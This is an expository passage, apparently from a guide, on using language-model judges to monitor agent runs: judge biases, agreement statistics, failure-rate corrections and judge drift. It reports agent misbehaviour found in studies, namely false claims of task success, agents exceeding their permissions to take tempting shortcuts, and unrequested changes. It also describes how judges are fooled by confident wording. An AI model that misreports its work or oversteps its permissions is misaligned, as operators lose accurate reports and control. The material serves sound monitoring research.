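*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

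Repeated votes from one model can add even less. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 among repeated votes from the same Qwen3 model. At those values, five votes are worth only about 1.05 independent ones. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. An operator with money for extra votes would usually gain more from a better judge, or from one that makes different mistakes.

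### Favouring the family

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. This is hard to measure because a family's answers may actually be better, so Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. When comparing Qwen's answers with other families', a Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% of the support, while the other judges gave it 54.4%. The difference of 7.6 points is Qwen's family preference, and the preferences of the four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. A simpler method, which compared the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for other families, had put Qwen's bias at 16 points because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

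Familiarity may partly explain the effect of model family on scores. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to each word fragment in an answer from their own family as to one in another family's answer. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the statistical effect of family fell by 61%. They do not treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect, since more predictable text may also be better.

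If judges favour their own answers because the text is familiar, hiding which model wrote each answer won't help much. In a medical test described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' identities reduced the effect by only about 8%.

Not every experiment finds that judges favour their own model family. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges scoring their own family leniently. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and Llama slightly favoured their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but Qwen scored its own family 2.8 points more harshly than the other judges did.

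Most of this evidence comes from comparisons or rankings. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested yes-or-no criteria, which are closer to monitoring. A program could also check these criteria, so the researchers knew when a judge was wrong. Self-preference was weaker than in pairwise comparison but did not disappear. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, only two of 12 judges clearly favoured their own outputs.

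On programming problems, most judges favoured their own code. When code failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as code by unrelated models. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes about other models' code, and overall it was right on 97% of the criteria. One plausible explanation for the bias is that a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code will misunderstand it again when checking the code. If the refund agent's model treats `pending_approval` as "paid", a judge built on the same model may do so too.

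A majority vote of judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it. On a set of medical conversations, Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria that described a fault than on criteria that described a merit, and more on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. The shop should phrase its criteria as requirements, use a judge from a different family than its agent, and check the judge's verdicts on tone with particular care.

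### The human standard

Human labels are an imperfect standard. Awuni and colleagues hired three researchers with graduate training to label 400 pairs and excluded one researcher's labels for poor quality. The other two researchers agreed on 66.5% of the pairs (κ = 0.482). In the MT-Bench experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed experts GPT-4's judgment when it differed from their own. The experts considered GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

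A fairer target for a judge is how well people agree with one another, which varies by task. Yang and colleagues compared judges with people on two datasets. On the first, people reached a κ of 0.920 and the best judge only 0.753, so the judge had clear room to improve. On the second, people reached 0.562 and the best judge 0.620. A κ of 0.6 can therefore be poor on one task and as good as a person's on another. Before rejecting a judge for low agreement, the shop should have two members of staff label the same runs independently. If they often disagree, the rubric probably needs to be clearer.

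Judges can also agree well with people on single outputs. *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark of newly coined Korean words, compared its judge with a human on 150 answers. They agreed on 81.3% with three possible grades (κ 0.72) and 89.3% with two (κ 0.77). Agreement was 91% on answers models gave from the word alone but 72% on definitions they gave when also shown the word's usage, so a single figure may not apply to every type of question, even within one benchmark.

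### Scoring one run at a time

When a judge scores one run at a time instead of comparing two answers, there are no ties and the order of answers cannot affect the result. Random error, sensitivity to wording and shared mistakes remain, and the judge's general severity matters much more. Severity largely cancels out in a comparison because it affects both answers, but in monitoring it directly changes the measured failure rate.

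*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this on student essays. Each judge gave nearly the same scores every time, but some judges scored too high and others too low. Repeating the scoring made the results more precise without correcting the error, and changing the temperature hardly affected how strictly the judges scored. Switching to a stricter judge can therefore look like drift. To avoid this, the shop can have both judges score the same stored runs before it switches.

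Yagubyan estimated a margin of error of ±1.2 points for a single score on a 10-point scale, so a fall from 9 to 8 on one run is not evidence of a problem. Separate yes-or-no criteria at least show which requirement the judge marked as unmet.

Kappa is harder to interpret in monitoring because most runs are good. *AdversaBench* (2026), which has judges give yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, explains that when one label dominates, expected agreement approaches observed agreement and κ collapses. The shop's judge had a κ of 0.53 when 10% of runs were bad. If only 1% are bad, its κ falls to 0.12, even though it still catches 80% of bad runs and passes 90% of good ones. The shop should therefore report sensitivity and specificity alongside κ. It can also use those two rates to correct the measured failure rate for the judge's errors.

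The same problem appears with coding agents. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a κ of 0.85 for one type of violation and slightly below zero for two others, although raw agreement was high. Much of the difference arises because some violations are rare, but the disagreements were also concentrated in runs with exceptionally long logs.

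## Judges that read whole agent runs

A judge that scores a single answer usually has all the relevant text in front of it, but an agent's run is much longer and may leave out evidence the judge needs. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, tested judges on 100 runs by a personal assistant, and the median run had 53 recorded events and 20 tool calls. In a run that long, a judge can easily overlook the one tool result that matters. It also has to take that result on trust, because the trace can't show whether a payment system, for example, really did what it reported. The run's success may also depend on the state of a database the judge never sees. The trace usually ends with the agent's own account of its work, which may be confident but wrong.

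### False success on τ²-bench

The kettle run is what *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a false success, in which the agent says it has completed the task but the records show otherwise. Advani collected 9,876 public runs by agents from eight model families on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench that adds simulated telecom customers to the airline and retail ones. Of these runs, 1,730 failed the benchmark's check of the final state. Advani sorted the failed runs by searching the closing message for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I'm unable to". This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. Human labels for 200 of the runs matched the phrase search 91.5% of the time.

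False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking. False successes made up almost half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check and change the system.

Advani then gave five judges about 95 false successes and 105 real successes. Each judge replied with a verdict and a confidence, which Advani converted into a failure score. There were five prompt strategies, and three of the judges also received the benchmark's full task specification, including the expected actions. The table shows the AUROC for each combination:

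| What the judge received | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Run without the closing message | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
| Full run and a checklist | 0.494 | 0.576 | 0.538 | 0.517 | 0.522 |
| Run without any agent text | 0.545 | 0.605 | 0.479 | 0.545 | 0.550 |
| Full run, to be read turn by turn | 0.458 | 0.590 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.513 |
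| Full run and the task specification | 0.529 | 0.632 | 0.528 | – | – |

The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, scored 0.640. With so few runs, that score has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so many of the differences between prompts could be due to chance.

Advani attributes this to judges treating confident wording as evidence of success. In a small experiment that supports this explanation, GPT-4o took runs in which the agent had failed and said so, and rewrote only the closing messages to claim that the task was done. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still did badly when Advani removed everything the agent had written.

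Advani also concludes that the judges had enough information but failed to use it, citing Sonnet's scores of 0.632 with the specification and 0.640 without the closing message. But those two prompts differ in other ways, and adding the specification to an otherwise identical prompt raised Sonnet's score from 0.576 to 0.632.

The test was hard on judges in several ways. Advani selected the false successes, but not the real ones, for their confident closing messages, so a judge influenced by a confident tone would do worse here than on an ordinary mix of failures. The system prompt told the judges to output only the verdict and confidence, so models without built-in reasoning could not work through the run first. All five models are also at least a year old. The result is good evidence against simply asking a judge whether the task was completed, but weaker evidence about what current judges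 can do with a better procedure.

Advani got better results with a much simpler method, training classifiers on the frequencies of words and word pairs in labelled runs. On new tasks, the classifiers scored about 0.83 to 0.85 and took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised this to 0.83.

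Advani reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs, but this comparison favours the classifier. The published figures imply that about 7% of runs in the classifier's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes, and this judge found 13%. The classifier's higher AUROC is better evidence, because the share of false successes does not affect that measure.

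Advani repeated the experiment on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, where the best judge scored 0.54. Every run in that judge test had failed, and the judges had to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, using only a list of calls. The score therefore does not show that judges mistake failures for successes.

### Reading the steps and checking the reply

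Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured how much seeing the steps of a run helps a judge. A script first handled refund requests correctly at a simulated support desk. A program then made many copies of these runs and inserted one fault into each, so every faulty run had a correct original to compare it with.

Qwen2.5-14B judged 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. Given only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs but also 33% of the correct ones. Four of the six fault types, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the reply unchanged, and the judge flagged runs with these faults exactly as often as their correct originals. When the same model received the whole trace and an instruction to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and no correct ones.

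That judge was still poor at checking the reply. The program had added an invented promise to the final message in 50 runs, and the judge flagged only nine. Eight of those nine contained the same sentence. The shop's rubric therefore needs its separate status criterion, which the kettle run fails.

These runs were short and the faults were artificial, so the perfect score on skipped checks may not carry over to real traces. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged every correct run when given the same instructions.

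### Web pages, phones and long traces

Judges can also be too strict. In 2025, Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels for success, unintended side effects and needless repetition. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges on 292 of these runs, 32% of which were successful. When the judges that generate text, which worked without screenshots, called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time. But they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Those rates imply that they passed at most about 9% of the failed runs. All the judges detected repetition well (F1 of 84% to 90%), but the text-generating ones scored only 27% to 34% on side effects. Only 19 runs had side effects, so those scores are imprecise, but an operator would still be unwise to rely on a general judge to notice changes an agent made without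 being asked.

Judges did better on phone agents, where screenshots show much of the final state. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Gu and colleagues collected 931 runs with human labels, about half of them successful. Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots per run agreed with the labels 90.9% of the time. Two human annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. Showing the judges only the last screenshot reduced accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. More elaborate procedures did not consistently improve results. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge used about 3,500 tokens per run, while one of the elaborate ones used 21,900 and was almost identical in accuracy.

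Three newer judges scored even higher on runs that answered questions about videos. *AgentVidBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro separated runs with right answers from runs with wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. The judges did not know the right answer, but they had a list of milestones to look for. They also had no hidden database state to check, since each run ended in an answer.

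Finding the faulty step is harder than recognising a failed run. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark by Deshpande and colleagues, contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors. A judge has to name the type of each error and the span where it occurred. Most of the traces come from research questions and the rest from software repair. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the software traces are much longer.

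More recent figures from other benchmarks suggest that long software runs remain difficult to judge. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tested whether six models could name the critical step in runs already known to have failed, and counted answers up to three steps early as correct. The models averaged 40% to 44% across seven sets of runs. They scored 51% to 66% on runs from τ²-bench but only 13% to 23% on runs from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of demanding programming tasks.

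### Asking judges why an agent overstepped

A judge's explanation can be less reliable than its verdict. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, studied agents that exceed their permissions because the extra access looks useful. Authorization drift happens within a single run and is unrelated to drift from a baseline. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for background. The researchers built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, and detected violations by checking tool calls against a list of forbidden ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its permissions in 57% of its runs.

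The list shows that an agent overstepped but not why. For 600 of these runs, the researchers asked three model judges to classify how the first violation related to the task and whether the agent had made some other error. The judges' agreement on the reasons for failure was barely better than chance, with a Fleiss kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.085.

The uneven distribution of labels may account for part of that low figure. When the judges labelled how each violation related to the task, their raw agreement was 92.4% but their kappa was only 0.045, because they put nearly every violation in the same category. Cao and colleagues treat both sets of labels as exploratory and did not compare them with human labels. An incident report should therefore present the forbidden call as the finding and a judge's account of the motive as a guess.

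### Wink: classifiers in production at Meta

Meta has used judges on real work by having each one look for a specific type of misbehaviour. For *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of coding-agent runs that the company's engineers had marked as disliked and identified types of misbehaviour in them. They then wrote a yes-or-no classifier for each type, using a language model and examples from users' complaints. They calibrated the classifiers on human-labelled samples and required a precision of at least 80%. Of the models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4 did best.

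Across about 43,000 production runs over five weeks, the classifiers flagged 29%:

| Misbehaviour | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| Repeated failures in calling tools | 14.0% |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |

Some runs appear in more than one row. The paper doesn't report sensitivity, so we can't tell how many misbehaving runs the classifiers missed. High precision suited Meta's purpose because the system sends the agent a correction whenever it detects a problem, and a false alarm would interrupt good work.

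According to another model judge, agents recovered after 91% of single corrections. Nanda and colleagues checked a few dozen of these verdicts by hand and found that about 86% of the claimed recoveries were real. Some agents would also have recovered without help. A 15-day trial in which half the traffic received corrections provides better evidence, because its results are counts that do not depend on a judge. The gains were modest. Failed tool calls fell by 4.2%, tokens per session by 5.3% and interventions by engineers by 4.2%.

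### Check the state, then ask for evidence

An operator can use code instead of the judge to answer questions such as whether the kettle refund was paid, then give the judge the answers along with the trace. In Mohammadi's experiment, eight coded rules caught every instance of four fault types without flagging a correct run. They missed every invented promise because none of them checked the reply, so a judge is still needed for such faults.

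When nobody has written a check in advance, the judge can inspect the system itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) restored the final state of files, databases and office documents from recorded runs and gave judges tools to examine them. For research tasks, the judges could search for sources. Access to tools raised the average F1 by 0.13, to 0.72. A shop copying this design should give the judge read-only access so that it can't issue refunds while checking them.

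Sanayei and colleagues combine access to the state with narrow questions and quoted evidence. Their system, Sauron, works through a rubric of yes-or-no criteria:

1. A model groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence.
2. An investigating model searches the trace and the final state in small portions. It proposes factual claims, each with the exact location of its source.
3. Code checks claims about exact values. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model sees only the claim and the cited passage.
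4. Another check accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and the system stores those claims with the verdict.

In one example, an assistant reported that it had updated a spending report. The saved report gave an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data in the trace added up to $1,832.48. Sauron marked the criterion as unmet and cited both figures. A reviewer can check such a verdict in seconds. However, the citation is only as trustworthy as the log, because a judge can't tell from the text alone whether someone has altered it.

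The researchers compared five systems on 2,586 human-labelled criteria from the 100 assistant runs, using GPT-5.6 Sol in each. F1 here measures how well a system finds unmet criteria:

| System | What it can inspect | F1 | Cost for 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
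| Autorubric | Final reply | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | $235 |

A strong model that read only the reply did badly, so newer models alone do not solve the problem. Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect both sources and still came last, so access alone is not enough either. In a separate test, Sauron caught 97% of inserted faults and flagged 2% of clean runs. It also beat TRAIL's own judge on all three of that benchmark's measures. Sauron's developers ran all these comparisons, and the assistant runs come from their company's internal collection.

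### Two-stage review

Sauron costs about $3 per run. At that rate, the shop's 1,000 runs would cost $3,000 a day, although the shop's runs are shorter and its rubric has four criteria instead of about 26. Two-stage review costs less because cheap rules pick candidates and a model reads only those.

In *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method to search 252,557 sessions from two agent products, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour in words, such as claiming that tests passed without running them. The system finds or writes a small program that looks for signs of it in the traces, such as tool errors, keywords or an unusual order of events. A cheap model then reads a condensed version of each candidate and confirms or rejects it. If the model rejects too many candidates, or the program finds too few, a stronger model revises the program.

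An average search scanned about 128,000 sessions without a language model and sent 706 candidates to the cheap model. In a comparison on three behaviours where each method could use 10 million tokens, two-stage review found 57 confirmed sessions on average, a plain keyword search followed by the same confirmation found 37, and having the model read whole sessions found 17. Two people independently checked 100 of the system's final examples, and both confirmed the behaviour in 84.

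TraceDance builds test sets from old traces and normally stops at 50 examples, so its developers had no need to find every case. A monitor does. Suppose the shop writes a rule that picks any run whose final message mentions a refund while the last tool result is anything other than "paid". If 10 of 1,000 runs are bad, and the rule picks 90% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones, the judge has to read only about 59 runs. With the sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% from the earlier example, and errors unrelated to the rule's, the result would be:

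| | Runs the judge reads | Bad runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| Rule, then judge | 59 | 7.2 | 5 | 59% |

The shop gets far fewer false alarms, and sensitivity falls only from 80% to 72%. But the judge never reads the bad runs that the rule doesn't pick, and the precision figure doesn't show how many there are. A rule for refunds would also miss a run in which the agent cancelled the wrong order. The shop therefore still needs a random sample of the other runs, and staff should read some of them too.

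## From judge verdicts to a failure rate

Two-stage review reduces the number of runs people have to read, but the shop also wants to know how often its agent fails. The share of runs the judge flags is a poor estimate of this, because when failures are rare, that share depends more on the judge than on the agent.

Suppose the shop now has a better judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It scores 10,000 runs, of which 100 (1%) are bad:

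| | Bad runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 / 585, or about 15%. A dashboard that treated every flag as a failure would show a failure rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true one.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged runs are the bad runs that the judge catches plus the good runs that it flags by mistake. If θ is the true failure rate, then:

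flagged rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

flagged rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop, the formula gives (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The paper estimates the share of correct answers rather than failures, so sensitivity and specificity are swapped in its version.

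### How well the shop has to know its judge

The numerator, 0.0085, is the small difference between a flagged rate of 5.85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The shop can count the flags exactly, but it has to estimate the false-alarm rate from runs that staff have labelled. If staff label 300 good runs and the judge passes 285 of them, the estimated specificity is 95%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 92.5% to 97.5%. The corrected failure rate changes greatly over that range:

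| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 92.5% | −2.0% |
| 94% | −0.2% |
| 95% | 1.0% |
| 96% | 2.2% |
| 97.5% | 3.8% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the shop would report zero. Lee and colleagues give an interval that allows for uncertainty in both the flagged rate and the judge's error rates. Leaving out their adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is:

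[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/g + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/b ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n runs, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and g and b are the numbers of good and bad runs that staff have labelled. With 300 good and 30 bad runs, the shop's result is 1% ± 2.9 points, so the interval is 0 to 3.9%. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 96% of the variance, so judging a million more runs would hardly narrow the interval.

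This interval is wide, but it is more trustworthy than one calculated from the flags alone. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals were also reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

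The shop may do better without the judge. If staff label 300 runs chosen at random and find three bad ones, the interval is 0.2% to 2.9%, which is narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues compared these two uses of a labelling budget for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and counting the human labels directly was more precise for all seven. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough as a judge to make the corrected estimate more precise. The judge helps most when about half the items are bad and least when failures are rare.

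The judge is still useful for deciding which runs to read. If staff read all 585 flagged runs, they will find the 90 bad ones. They can then read 300 of the 9,415 unflagged runs, chosen at random. Most likely, none of those will be bad, in which case at most about 1% of the unflagged runs, or 94, are bad. The total is then between 90 and 184, a failure rate of 0.9% to 1.8%. This takes 885 labels and no estimate of the judge's error rates. Labelling 885 runs chosen at random from all runs would give a wider range, roughly 0.5% to 1.9%.

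### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the flagged rate and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that staff have also labelled. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in all runs − flagged rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the labelled runs are a random sample of the same traffic. With 300 labelled runs, the shop's margin of error would be about ±2.5 points with ordinary PPI and ±1.1 with human labels alone. The best λ is only about 0.15, and at that weight 10,000 verdicts add only as much information as 43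 more human labels would. If 20% of runs failed, the same judge would make 300 labels as informative as about 870.

### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity together, and restrict the last two to a plausible range. Their method needs a small set of runs with both human and judge labels and a much larger set with judge labels only. A labelled run falls into one of four groups, with these probabilities:

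| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad run | θ × Se | θ × (1 − Se) |
| Good run | (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp) | (1 − θ) × Sp |

For a run without a human label, only the verdict is known. The probability of a flag, f, is the sum of the first column. The method chooses the values of θ, Se and Sp that make all the observed counts most probable, by maximising:

Σ (labelled runs in each group) × ln(probability of the group) + (other runs flagged) × ln f + (other runs passed) × ln(1 − f)

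This is ordinary maximum likelihood, with a constraint that comes from the labelled runs. The method starts by treating every value of sensitivity and specificity as equally likely, updates those probabilities using the labels, and allows only the middle 75% of each resulting distribution. Suppose the shop's 300 labelled runs include three bad ones, all flagged, and 297 good ones, 15 of them flagged. The method then restricts sensitivity to between about 59% and 97%, and specificity to between 93.1% and 96.1%.

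The bounds make the estimate less variable but can bias it. A 75% range will miss the true value about one time in four, and Shen and colleagues show that when the judge's error rates are fixed at wrong values, the resulting bias does not shrink as data accumulate. When failures are rare, almost all of that bias comes from the false-alarm rate. At a failure rate of 1%, an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as the same error in sensitivity. The method also uses the same labels to set the bounds and to fit the model, which Shen and colleagues' theory does not cover.

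On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and of another standard estimator. Achieving the same reduction by adding human labels would take roughly 10% more of them. A version that groups the runs by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately had up to about 30% lower error than the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

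These results do not carry over to failures as rare as the shop's. In one of the simulations, 1% of outputs were bad and the judge had a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. With 100 human labels, the constrained method had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 7.7 percentage points. Simply counting the bad outputs among the 100 labels would have a typical error of 1.0 point. The constrained method's average estimate was 1.8%, so a few very large errors must account for most of the 7.7. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no bad outputs, in which case the labels cannot be used to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

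### When the judge changes

Suppose the shop replaces its judge with one that has the same sensitivity but a specificity of 97% instead of 95%. On the same 10,000 runs, the new judge flags the same 90 bad runs but only 297 good ones. Flags fall from 585 to 387, about a third, although the agent has not changed. If the shop keeps the old specificity in its formula, the corrected failure rate is −1.3%.

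The switch could also hide a real rise in failures. If the agent's failure rate tripled to 3% in the same week, the new judge would flag 561 runs, still fewer than before.

Yang and colleagues studied judge replacement by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judge. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax on four datasets. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size gave a statistically significant improvement, and only on two of the datasets. On one of them, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points when comparing pairs of answers, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

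The releases can still give different results in a monitor. The shop's new judge is right on 96.9% of runs, up from 95.0% for the old one, and it flags a third fewer runs. A benchmark can be too small to detect a change in accuracy that would greatly change the number of flags.

Other updates have had larger effects. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave a single identical score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the top-ranked group changed from version 3.1. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone reading a few of them might not have noticed anything wrong. Newer versions weren't consistently stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 in a separate test.

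Changing a judge's prompt can have the same effect as changing its model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told a Gemini judge to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average scores fell by as much as 0.15 for chatbot answers and 0.23 for summaries.

The log should therefore store the judge's exact model version, full prompt and settings with every verdict. Without these details, an auditor who sees the flagged rate fall from 5.85% to 3.87% cannot tell whether the agent improved or the shop changed its judge.

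### Comparing the old judge with the new one

If both judges score the same stored runs before the switch, any difference in the flags comes from the judges. Staff then need to label only the runs on which the verdicts differ to find out which judge is right more often. To correct future failure rates, the shop also needs the new judge's sensitivity and specificity. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the new judge can score the existing labelled set, so measuring them takes no new human labels.

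Zhang and Yang propose a similar check for judges that give numerical scores, using about 200 calls. If the new judge no longer separates good items from bad, the operator should not deploy it. If its ranking differs from the old judge's by more than a judge's own rankings differ between two passes, the operator should rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If its scores are only higher or lower overall, the operator need only convert the old scores to the new scale.

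A small test can underestimate the effect of changing the judge model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 12.5% of 48 test proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, but 33% of the larger pool. Converting the scores reduced the 33% only to 19%.

A provider may also change a judge without telling anyone. To detect this, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items, called anchors. The agent's behaviour cannot affect the anchors, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. One sequential test runs on the anchor scores and another on the agent's live scores. If both raise an alarm at about the same time, the monitor attributes the alarms to a change in the judge.

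Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the monitor detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. In the test with the stricter prompt, the monitor attributed the change to the agent in 10 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and in none of the 120 streams of summaries. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams of chatbot answers.

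A change in the judge has to show up in the anchor scores before it triggers the agent alarm. In another test, with 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, the monitor misattributed most changes in the judge to the agent.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes how a team maintains a model judge in production. Every week, several people label about 300 explanations of why a system recommended an item. If the judge agrees with the majority much less often than a typical rater does, the team revises the judge's rubric. A person reviews the new rubric before it goes live, and the team keeps the old one so it can switch back. The weekly sample deliberately contains a larger share of new items than ordinary traffic does, so anyone using it to estimate a failure rate would have to reweight it.

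### When the labelled runs differ from live traffic

If runs fail more or less often in the labelled set than in live traffic, PPI gives a biased estimate, but the Rogan–Gladen correction still works provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose the shop reuses an old labelled set in which 10% of runs were bad. The judge flags 13.5% of that set, 3.5 points more than the true rate. Ordinary PPI subtracts those 3.5 points from the live flagged rate of 5.85% and gives an estimate of about 2.4% when the true rate is 1%. PPI therefore suits a fresh random sample of live runs.

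The Rogan–Gladen correction also fails if the judge's error rates on live runs differ from those used in the correction. Suppose customers start writing longer messages and the judge's specificity on live runs falls from 95% to 93%. It now flags 783 runs. The shop, still using 95%, calculates a failure rate of 3.3%, so the agent appears to fail about three times as often as before.

Changing the agent's model can cause the same problem, because a judge may recognise one model's mistakes more easily than another's. Fiedler had two judges mark biology answers by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's uncorrected marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With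 separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma higher but estimated its lead at about 15 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, alongside any corrected rate, and checking them separately for each model under comparison. For the shop, that means labelling a fresh sample after every major update to the agent. If the judge's error rates have changed, the shop should not use the old ones to compare the agent's failure rates before and after the update.

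## How an agent's log is made tamper-evident

The shop's measured failure rate depends on traces and verdicts stored in files the shop controls. After the kettle complaint, an employee could open the log and change `pending_approval` to `approved`. Methods for exposing such an edit existed long before language-model agents, and designers of agent logs have mostly reused them.

### Fingerprints and chains

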